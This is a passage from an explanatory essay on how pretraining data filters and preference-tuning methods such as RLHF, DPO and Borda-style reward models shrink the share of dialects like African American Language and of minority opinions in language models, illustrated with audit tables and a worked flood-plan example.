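Gururangan and colleagues found little sign that the filter selects for accuracy or skill. News articles from reliable and unreliable outlets had the same distribution of scores, and Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

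*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten filters on a far wider range of writing than high-school newspapers. It extracted website owners' interests, occupations and locations from the pages where they describe themselves, across 10.3 million sites, and then scored another page from each site. Again the filters sorted largely by subject. If a developer kept only the tenth of pages that scored highest on a GPT-3-style classifier, 38 per cent of the pages by news correspondents would remain. If the developer discarded only the lowest-scoring tenth, 33 per cent of the pages by home inspectors would be removed.

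Location mattered most for the filters that check whether a page is in English. The language detector CLD2 was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language. Others were in English, but the detectors misidentified the language because the pages contained local names.

Lucy and colleagues found that a set of simple rules about length, repetition and common words removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals' pages, which tended to be longer and less repetitive. They had expected filters to favour organisations, which can pay editors. The result is mildly encouraging for people who write online in their own voice. However, the study started from pages that a language detector had rated more likely than not to be English, so it may have left out writing very far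 from standard English.

### African American Language in 12 collections

Deas and colleagues searched 12 mostly English collections for AAL, using a classifier developed on Twitter posts. They counted a document as AAL if the classifier gave AAL a higher probability than any other label.

| Collection | Documents searched | Share labelled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 176 million (sample) | 0.18% |
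| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| C4 without its blocklist | 395 million | 0.11% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 38 million (sample) | 0.03% |
| RedPajama, first version | 968 million | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

The RedPajama-v2 figure has a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, and Deas and colleagues' raw counts for the sample work out at about 0.39 per cent. Both figures are far below the Black share of the United States population, which is roughly an eighth. The comparison is loose, though, because many African Americans do not speak AAL, and those who do may write mostly mainstream English online.

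FineWeb-Edu is a selection from FineWeb, so comparing those two rows comes close to a before-and-after test of the educational-value filter. The AAL share in FineWeb-Edu is about a thirtieth of the share in FineWeb. Deas and colleagues expected a low figure because FineWeb-Edu's developers wanted teaching material rather than everyday speech.

All these numbers depend on the classifier, whose labels were often wrong. Three native speakers of AAL with a background in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts it had labelled as AAL. They found features of AAL in only 23 to 45 per cent, depending on the classifier's confidence, and the share was lowest where confidence was highest. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names, and a few were in other varieties, such as Hawaiian Creole.

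In the version of C4 that developers train on, the readers thought 51 per cent of the texts with AAL features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-written. The rest included companies' social media posts that imitated AAL and forum posts that exaggerated it. About 12 per cent of the documents labelled AAL shared a run of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, which are part of Black culture but a poor guide to how people talk.

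We can use these judgments to make a rough correction. If we weight each confidence level by its number of documents, about 42 per cent of the texts in the pool the readers' sample came from have AAL features. If native speakers wrote 49 per cent of those, only about a fifth of the labelled documents are authentic AAL, and the share in C4 falls from 0.07 to about 0.015 per cent. The real figure could be quite different, because the readers saw only texts for which the classifier's confidence was at least 0.5, and nearly four-fifths of the labelled documents in C4 fall below that. The classifier can also miss AAL in a long document that is mostly in mainstream English, such as a news report that quotes a speaker.

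The readers also judged 28.9 per cent of the AAL texts inappropriate for a model to produce and 24.5 per cent stereotyping. They agreed about stereotypes no more than chance would predict, so the 24.5 per cent reflects little more than three people's separate opinions.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters on texts from RedPajama-v2. Half the texts were labelled AAL and half White Mainstream English, the researchers' term for the variety associated with White Americans and common in sources like Wikipedia. Thirteen of the filters, including ones for language, toxicity and quality, gave the AAL texts lower scores on average, which makes those texts more likely to be removed. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as their model of good text.

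The poor labels weaken this result as well. For the AAL half of the sample, Deas and colleagues used texts labeled AAL with a confidence of at least 0.8, but in C4 the readers had found AAL features in fewer than a third of such texts. Part of the difference may come from junk pages, such as lists of search terms, which a filter should reject. Length may also contribute, since the AAL texts were about a third shorter on average.

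A further experiment used transcripts of natural AAL speech, about which there is no such doubt. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the transcripts higher than hip-hop lyrics or AAL tweets. But Deas and colleagues did not include transcripts of mainstream speech, so the experiment cannot show whether the filters treat the two varieties equally. I think filters probably remove authentic AAL at a higher rate than mainstream English, because the blocklist counts and most filters' scores both suggest this, but the size of the difference is still unknown.

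Switching the filters off would therefore restore more lyrics, imitations and keyword lists than ordinary African American Language (AAL), which people mostly speak and seldom post as transcripts. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the representation of AAL more than filtering does.

### Sentences that mention minority groups

Filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four data filters and three safety classifiers, which screen messages to and from a deployed model. The test sentences came from Common Crawl and mentioned a gender or a place of origin. In the results for transgender and cisgender mentions, "Shutterstock" refers to the blocklist that C4 used.

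| System | Kind | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock | Data filter, word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase | Data filter, list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma | Data filter, toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | Data filter, abuse classifier | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama-Guard | Safety classifier | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | Safety classifier | 33.0% | 48.1% |
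| Qwen3Guard | Safety classifier | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Four of the seven systems flagged transgender mentions 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as cisgender ones, but only one of the four is a data filter. The other three data filters showed little difference or flagged cisgender mentions slightly more often. The evidence of a disparity is therefore stronger for safety classifiers than for filters that remove training data. The four systems that flagged transgender mentions more often also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

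Stranisci and colleagues calculated these figures only for sentences that at least one of the four data filters had already flagged, so the percentages don't mean that the blocklist would delete three-quarters of web text about transgender people. They also don't show whether the blocklist flags transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones. Suppose the filters flagged 10 out of 1,000 transgender mentions and 100 out of 1,000 cisgender ones, and the blocklist was responsible for 8 of the 10 and 50 of the 100. Its rates in the table would be 80 and 50 per cent, even though it had flagged about six times as many cisgender mentions. The real numbers may be nothing like this, but the published rates cannot rule it out.

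The figures by region need even more caution. The blocklist flagged 99.3 per cent of Central American mentions and Qwen3Guard 98.7 per cent, while Hatebase flagged 0.2 per cent. Rates so close to 100 per cent are more likely to result from many near-identical sentences from a few sources, such as one advertisement copied across many pages, than from a system's treatment of a whole region. The confidence intervals would not show this, because they are calculated as if each sentence were independent.

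Two linguistics undergraduates then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that a data filter had flagged and 91.3 per cent of those that a safety classifier had flagged. For example, several systems had flagged a film review that mentions a drag queen modelled on an activist, but the students would have kept it. The percentages would probably be lower for flagged text in general. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are less likely to be clearly harmful than sentences that every system flags. The students also agreed with each other only moderately, and nobody could speak for all the groups mentioned.

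Still, the students' reasons provide some of the little direct evidence on how filters treat opinions. The students chose to keep 54 sentences because they expressed a political view. One was an accusation that the Democratic Party was using asylum to bring in future voters. No data filter flagged it, but all three safety classifiers did. People would disagree about whether that sentence is a viewpoint or a falsehood.

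Studies of image filters have found similar results. Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that a common filter for captioned images excluded data from LGBTQ+ people, older women and younger men at higher rates, according to Lucy and colleagues.

### Training on filtered and unfiltered text

A team at EPFL, the Swiss university, found that models trained on filtered text knew no less about the world's cultures, despite how much the filters remove. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) used several quality classifiers to choose the best-scoring 10 per cent of web text in each language, and trained models of three sizes on it. For comparison, they trained models on text that had passed only simpler rules. The models scored as follows on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in many languages.

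| Model size (parameters) | Simpler rules only | Top 10 per cent, range across classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28.2% | 28.7–29.6% |
| 3 billion | 30.1% | 30.3–30.9% |
| 8 billion | 38.0% | 37.8–38.6% |

Filtering left regional knowledge unchanged or slightly better. This is good evidence that a quality classifier need not erase regional facts, but a loss would have been hard to detect. The smallest models scored only a little above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers. The 8-billion-parameter models had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, so they had mostly learned what they knew about Brazil or Japan before the experiment began. The filtered text made up only the last 63 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the total.

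Sabolčec and colleagues also selected text separately within each language. This avoided using a single threshold for the whole web, which could have removed far more of some languages than of others.

They used a second test, CulturalBench, only to compare filters with one another and with the 8-billion-parameter model before its final phase, so it does not measure how much performance the model loses through filtering. But the languages used to train a filter can affect the score. The model scored 61.6 per cent with a classifier trained on examples in 100 languages as well as English, and 59.3 per cent with the same kind of classifier trained on English alone.

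In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five filters to a random sample of Common Crawl containing about 670 million tokens. The strictest filter kept 2.1 per cent of the sample. They trained models of many sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version, going over the same text repeatedly. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better with the unfiltered sample than with any filtered version. Adding documents with their words in random order even improved large models.

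Mohri and colleagues measured success by how well a model predicted new text from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of machine-written text. Two of these had already been filtered, so the discarded pages helped models predict the kind of text that filters select. None of the three would show whether the models had improved at AAL.

The advantage appears only with a very large amount of computing. For the whole of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would overtake text passed through one standard set of filters only at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the figure they give for the largest training runs. Developers will therefore have a practical reason to filter for years yet. But because that reason is limited computing, a developer who wanted to keep more dialect could loosen a filter and train for longer, without expecting lasting damage to a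 large model. Mohri and colleagues do expect harm from falsehoods that look like reliable text, if they were common.

They also offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. It has to learn several tasks, each with its own kind of input, and can represent at most *r* independent patterns. If *r* is at least the number of tasks, it can learn them all. If *r* is smaller, the best it can do is to keep the *r* strongest patterns, and its extra error is the sum of the squares of the strengths it leaves out:

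extra error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

In the simplest case, where the tasks do not overlap and differ only in how common they are, each task's σ² is proportional to its frequency. A model that is too small then drops the rarest tasks first. If a dialect behaves like one of these tasks, a small model may fail to learn it even when it is left in the data. Real language models are much more complicated than this one, so the argument is only suggestive.

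### How cultural facts can survive when dialects and opinions do not

The EPFL results and the audits of AAL seem to conflict because they measure different things. A test of cultural knowledge has questions in standard language, each with one accepted answer. A model can learn that answer from any page that states it, and quality classifiers tend to keep pages that state facts about festivals, laws or rivers in standard prose.

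Suppose 1,000 pages give the date of a local festival, 950 in standard English and 50 in dialect. A filter keeps 95 of the standard pages and one of the dialect pages, so the dialect's share falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. All 96 remaining pages still give the date, so a test of festival dates would show no loss in the model's knowledge. It might even show a gain, because the filter also removes junk and the model may then learn the date more easily.

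Filters can remove opinions in the same way. Suppose the Cumbrian farmer and her allies argue for flooding the meadows in forum posts, while the council's polished reports recommend the wall and mention the meadows in one sentence. If a filter keeps the reports and drops the posts, a model trained on the remaining text can still define a flood meadow and list the four plans. But it will lack most of the arguments for flooding the meadows and any indication of how many people in the town support the idea.

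Finding such losses would require training one copy of a model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then testing how each interprets "the creek be rising" or how well each argues for the meadows. Neither Sabolčec and colleagues nor Mohri and colleagues ran this kind of test.

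## Mathematical results: when preference tuning favours the majority

Preference tuning can remove a viewpoint that survived filtering and pretraining. Researchers can write down exactly the target that the standard methods optimise for, so they can predict some of this loss without training a model. When raters choose between two answers and the starting model favours neither, the target gives the majority's answer a much larger share than the majority's share of raters. With three or more answers, the answer that most raters rank first can lose.

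### From raters' choices to scores

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choices between two options that dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r, called its reward, and assumes that the chance of choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With equal scores the chance is 50 per cent, and with a difference of 1.39 it is 80 per cent. The formula also works in reverse. If a share p of raters choose A, the difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds:

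r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A reward model learns scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, normally without information about who made each choice. An 80/20 split between responses A and B therefore produces the same scores whether 80% of raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, or every rater prefers A but picks B by mistake 20% of the time.

### The objective and its optimum

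The developers then tune the language model to maximise this quantity:

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives it, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it. E[r(y)] is the average reward of the tuned model's answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over all answers of π(y) × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)), which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they differ more. β (beta) sets the weight of the penalty for differing from the reference model.

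For two answers, we can find the best tuned model with a little calculus. Let q be the tuned model's probability of answer A and q₀ the reference model's. Setting the derivative of the objective with respect to q to zero gives

r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(q₀ / (1 − q₀))]

Replacing the difference in rewards with ln(p / (1 − p)) and rearranging gives

q / (1 − q) = q₀ / (1 − q₀) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

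The tuned model's odds are thus the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the rule for any number of answers, which is to multiply each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the formula raises the raters' odds to between the 10th and the 100th power. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the tuned model gives the majority's answer this often:

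| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 88% | More than 99.9999% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 99.9999% | Practically 100% |

Only β = 1 preserves the split. At β = 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 in the bottom row become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to 1.

The effect on the flood plans is even larger, because the farmer's view has less support. Suppose the reference model gives the four plans equally often and the raters' scores reflect the town's support, which is 55 per cent for the wall, 20 per cent for dredging, 15 per cent for moving houses and 10 per cent for flooding the meadows. At β = 0.1, the tuned model recommends the wall 99.996 per cent of the time and flooding the meadows about once in 25 million answers.

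Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same optimum, so this arithmetic applies to it too. Without any penalty, as in the later training stage of *Olmo 3*, the optimal model always gives the top-scoring answer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that this is unstable, because an answer's probability jumps from 0 to 1 when its support moves from just under half to just over half.

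The formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so two developers who both report β = 0.1 may sharpen opinion by different amounts if their reward models use different scales.

### Does the penalty cause the collapse?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising the average reward and says the penalty only counteracts this. The formula supports the second account in one respect, because strengthening the penalty (raising β) makes the model less extreme, while removing it makes the collapse complete.

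But Slocum and colleagues have identified a real problem with the penalty, which combines two separate terms:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = entropy of π + average of ln π_ref(y)

The first term rewards variety, because entropy measures how widely the model spreads its answers. The second rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. The same β multiplies both. Keeping the raters' proportions requires an entropy weight of 1, but β = 0.1 sets it to a tenth of that. Raising β to 1 also ties the model ten times more tightly to the reference model and gives up much of the improvement that tuning was meant to bring. Soft Preference Learning, the remedy that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives the two terms separate weights.

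*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that any answer the reference model can give keeps a probability above zero. This offers little protection in practice. In the 80/20 example, the minority's answer keeps a probability of about one in a million, which no user would notice.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that without a penalty, diversity keeps falling during training, and that a penalty preserves part of the base model's variety. This benefit depends on the base model already being reasonably capable. If the base model gives a valid option a low probability, the penalty helps keep that probability low.

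### Majorities inherited from the reference model

The penalty can also favour an answer that most raters reject. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that this happens even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

Suppose the reference model recommends the wall 99 times as often as the meadows, because its training data contained many council reports and few forum posts. Raters then prefer the meadows by 60 to 40. At β = 1, the odds in favour of the wall are 99 × (40/60), or 66 to 1, so the tuned model still recommends the wall 98.5 per cent of the time, down from 99 per cent. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the minority's preference practically vanishes, preference collapse.

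A smaller β gives the raters more influence. At β = 0.1 the wall's share falls to 63 per cent, and at β = 0.05 to 3 per cent. A value of about 0.081 would match the raters' split exactly on this question. But on a question where the reference model was balanced, the same value would turn an 80/20 split among raters into near certainty. No single β can keep the raters' proportions on every question, because the reference model's own split differs between questions.

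According to Xiao and colleagues, replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same mathematical family does not remove the problem. Stopping the training early does not remove it either, because the model is still moving towards a biased target. Earlier stages of training therefore also affect how minority viewpoints fare in preference tuning. For example, a filter that removes the farmer's posts from the pretraining data lowers the starting odds that preference tuning multiplies.

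### Pooled raters and the Borda count

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that combining preferences by majority voting or averaging suppresses minority viewpoints. The formula supports this when there are two answers, but standard reward models follow a different rule when there are more than two.

In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average rate of winning against the others. When people rank three options, this is equivalent to giving an option two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third.

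Suppose 100 raters rank three of the town's plans. Sixty put the wall first, dredging second and the meadows third. The other 40 put dredging first, the meadows second and the wall third.

| Plan | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Dredging | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Meadows | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Dredging wins, although 60 per cent of the raters put the wall first. If the meadows plan were not among the answers, the wall would win by 60 to 40. Tuning exaggerates whichever result the comparisons produce. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all three pairs puts dredging 0.31 above the wall, so with an even reference model and β = 0.1 the tuned model recommends dredging about 95 per cent of the time. Without the meadows plan in the comparisons, it recommends the wall 98 per cent of the time, even though the raters' preferences are the same.

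The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. In real tuning, the model usually writes the answers being compared, so raters see its common answers more often than its rare ones. If the wall and dredging are equally common, dredging wins only when meadows answers make up more than a fifth of what raters see. The share of meadows answers can therefore determine which of the other two wins, even though meadows cannot win.

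Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. If the 60 supporters of the wall pretended to prefer the meadows to dredging, dredging would fall to 80 points and the wall would win with 120. A coordinated majority could regain its victory this way, and a coordinated minority could try something similar.

The Borda result has limits. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that it holds when the reward model can give any answer any score, but not when scores must be a weighted sum of fixed features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a 2025 result that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities when only one person labels each comparison. Many preference datasets have one label per pair, but a reward model generalises across similar answers, so I expect it still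 averages conflicting verdicts from different raters on nearly identical pairs.

Dong and colleagues study preferences that no set of scores can represent. Suppose two-thirds of raters prefer the wall to dredging, two-thirds prefer dredging to the meadows, and two-thirds prefer the meadows to the wall. This pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, can arise even when each rater has a consistent ranking. The three score differences around the cycle always add up to zero, but matching these preferences requires them to add up to 3 × ln 2, about 2.1. The best compromise gives all three plans the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

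A cruder reward model can hide such cycles by treating different answers as the same. If it cannot distinguish flooding the meadows from doing nothing, for instance, it gives both the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that richer features reduce this loss of information but can expose more cycles. On one synthetic and three real datasets, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A more capable reward model can therefore recognise more minority positions without being able to represent the disagreement about them.

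Developers could choose other voting rules. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) builds two of them into the reward model's training. The Copeland rule counts how many rivals each answer beats by majority, and the Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise choices. In the town example, both would pick the wall. They would follow the majority more faithfully than Borda does, but that would not help the farmer.

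### Strength of preference and distortion

All of these rules count how many people prefer an answer and give little or no weight to how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US government grant for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing this information and the other 20 per cent gain 20 points, mentioning the grant raises average benefit by 3.2 points, but 80 per cent of users would still prefer an answer without it.

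Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from such choices alone, even with unlimited data. Pooling is harmless in the special case where raters' opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. The grant does not fit that case, because opinions differ far more about it than about most advice. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving strong preferences more weight could be dangerous if those preferences are extreme.

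*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much this can reduce average utility. It defines distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a tuning method achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means that average utility could have been five times as high in the worst case. The paper assumes that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses between answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model. It uses β for how sharply choices follow utility, but this section uses s to avoid confusion with the penalty weight.

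If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

RLHF without a penalty is only certain to stay within the square of this number.

| Sharpness s | How often a rater picks an answer of utility 1 over one of utility 0 | Best guarantee for any method | Upper bound for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
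| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The guarantee gets worse when people more reliably choose the option they prefer, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they prefer it. People with a weak preference sometimes waver, which shows that the preference is weak. If they almost never waver, they give the same answers as people who care a lot.

The proof uses a small minority with a great deal at stake. For s = 5, suppose 9.2 per cent of the town would get a utility of 1 from flooding the meadows and 0 from any other plan. Everyone else would get 0 from flooding them and 0.04 from any other plan. The minority nearly always chooses flooding, while the rest reject it only 55 per cent of the time because they hardly care. These effects cancel out, so every comparison between plans ends in a 50/50 split. Flooding the meadows would produce about 2.5 times the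 average utility of any other plan, but the pooled data don't distinguish it from the others. With a long list of plans, a tuning method would almost certainly choose a different one.

The KL penalty can make RLHF's worst case far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially in s. Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example in which tuning, surprisingly, favours a tiny minority. In a version with s = 10, 999 of every 1,000 raters love answer C (utility 1), mildly like A (0.1) and get nothing from B, while the remaining rater wants only B. Almost every comparison involves C. Because of that one rater, B beats C about 0.10 per cent of the time, while A beats C about 0.06 per cent of the time, so the reward model scores B above A. If the reference model hardly ever writes C, a tuned model that must stay close to it can only shift between A and B, and it shifts to B. Average utility is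 then about a hundredth of what A would have given.

This happens only if C appears in the comparisons more than 1,000 times as often as A or B, even though the reference model almost never writes it. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the compared answers come from the reference model itself, which is closer to common practice. I read the example as a warning about tuning one model on comparisons of another model's answers, not as a prediction for ordinary tuning.

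Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) is an alternative to RLHF that, without using scores, looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the best possible guarantee for average welfare, with or without a limit on how far the model may move from the reference model. Protecting average welfare is different from representing minorities, however. Kim and colleagues show that without such a limit, NLHF still gives the majority's answer every time when there are two answers and one has a tiny lead.

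### Why pairwise choices hide the size of groups

A developer who wants distributional pluralism needs to know how common each view is in the population. Kim and colleagues show that pairwise choices do not always reveal this. Suppose half of one town ranks the wall first, dredging second and the meadows third, and the other half ranks them in the opposite order. In a second town, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair of plans splits 50/50 in both towns, but nobody in the first town ranks dredging first, while a third of people in the second town do. Because the overall win rates are identical, a method that uses only those rates cannot match the distribution of views in both towns.

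Rankings of at least three answers would help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result that such rankings are necessary to identify different types of rater. Recording who made each choice would also help, because developers could then see which preferences occur together.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (October 2026), instead let the model give different groups different answers. Their method, GLHF, starts with a list of groups that may overlap, such as farmers and people under 30. It learns from one comparison per user and, with enough data, achieves Gölz and colleagues' best guarantee for every listed group at once. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the model is allowed to give, that group's distortion approaches 1. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees,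 GLHF's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

The guarantee is weaker for small groups because the error depends on the number of comparisons from each group. Giving a group that makes up 1 per cent of users the same protection as the whole population takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total. The method also requires knowing which groups a user belongs to. If everyone in the town asks the same question, GLHF may give the farmer an answer about the meadows and her neighbour an answer about the wall. This serves both of their preferences but may leave the neighbour no more aware of the farmer's plan than before.

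Personalised answers also don't help when a system makes one decision for everybody, such as who receives a donated kidney. For such cases, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise average welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. The proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, which makes the limits simple constraints on the optimisation. Somebody still has to decide how much harm to allow, and MaxMin-RLHF, which protects the worst-off group above all, is only one option.

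### How well the assumptions hold

The 99.9999 per cent figure assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. Real training may stop well before that, leaving more variety than the formula predicts, but it can also leave less. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tuned very simple models, which choose each token based only on the one before, from eight random starting points, with a reward for valid outputs and β set to 0.02. The tuned models produced valid outputs 99.6 per cent of the time, but their total variation distance from the intended mix of outputs averaged 70 points out of 100. A model of the same kind could have come within 36 points. When a model cannot represent the optimum, training may therefore settle on something even narrower. These models are tiny, so the experiment shows only that this can happen.

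DPO is also easier to overfit because, as Raheja and Pochhi note, its penalty applies only at the optimum and does not restrain the model during training.

The formula also matters for minority views only if raters disagree because they have different preferences. If everyone prefers the same answer and some people click the wrong button, turning 80 per cent into 99.9999 per cent corrects mistakes without suppressing a minority view. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, a standard dataset from Anthropic. (Xiao and colleagues give the same figure but seem to attribute it to the raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT.) If every question is equally contested, that rate means raters split about 75 to 25 on each pair. At β = 0.1, tuning would raise the majority's answer to 99.999 per cent.

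Slocum and colleagues report that researchers think much of this disagreement is random, and suggest that this may explain why their own method worked less well when they aimed for exact proportions. But there is evidence that some of it is systematic. The HH-RLHF dataset combines comparisons in which raters looked for helpful answers with comparisons in which they looked for harmless answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, and measured how much of the variation the answer itself explained. In one version, the answer explained 89 per cent of the variation for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. The different instructions had produced disagreement that a single score could not represent. This is a difference between tasks, however, and does not show how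 much groups of people differ.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites studies in which models predicted the majority's preferences well but systematically mispredicted those of minority raters. Purely random errors would not produce that pattern. The share of disagreement that is genuine probably varies greatly with the question. I expect most disagreement about a sum or a recipe to be carelessness, and most disagreement about the flood wall to be genuine. Asking the same raters the same question twice would help separate the two, because raters with a settled opinion should give the same answer both times.

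The last assumption is that the model chooses between a few answers, but it actually writes whole texts. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model has a vast space of possible outputs. Xiao and colleagues had two older models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, each write two answers to the same prompt. The reference model usually assigned one answer an overwhelmingly higher probability, although the reward model's preferences were much more even. They present this as evidence that preference collapse occurs in practice.

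But these are probabilities of exact wordings, and they may have little to do with viewpoints. If each token has a probability of one half, an answer that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less probable, even if it says the same thing. To find how often a model favours the meadows, we have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that argue for them. The two-answer formula holds for these totals only if all texts that favour the same plan get the same reward.

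They generally won't, because raters also respond to length, tone and polish, and tuning sharpens these preferences too. Suppose raters are evenly divided between the wall and the meadows, but the model writes better arguments for the wall, so raters choose its wall answers by 60 to 40. At β = 0.1, the tuned model recommends the wall 98 per cent of the time. The same could happen with dialect. If raters choose the standard English version of an answer over the African American Language (AAL) version by 55 to 45, and the reference model writes both equally often, the tuned model uses standard English 88 per cent of the time.

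## Survey comparisons: how closely models match the spread of human opinion

Researchers can use opinion polls to test the mathematical predictions, because pollsters have already recorded how populations divide on thousands of questions. The researchers ask a model the same questions, calculate the share of its answers that each option receives, and compare those shares with the population's.

Survey comparisons estimate the share of a model's answers that goes to each option in different ways. Some use the probability the model gives to each option's letter. Some have the model answer many times, often as a different respondent each time, and count the answers. Others ask the model what percentage of people would choose each option. A model can do well by one method and badly by another.

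### Wasserstein distance and dispersion retention

Suppose a pollster asks people in the Cumbrian town to rate the idea of letting the meadows flood from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favour), and three invented models answer the same question.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Dispersion retention | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 30% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 2.4 | | |
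| Model A | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 2.4 | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 25% | 35% | 20% | 15% | 5% | 2.4 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| Model C | 10% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 3.6 | 1.00 | 1.2 |

Dispersion retention is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the people's answers. The town's standard deviation is 1.28 and Model A's is 0.49, so Model A's dispersion retention is 0.38. A value above 1 means the model's answers are more spread out than the people's.

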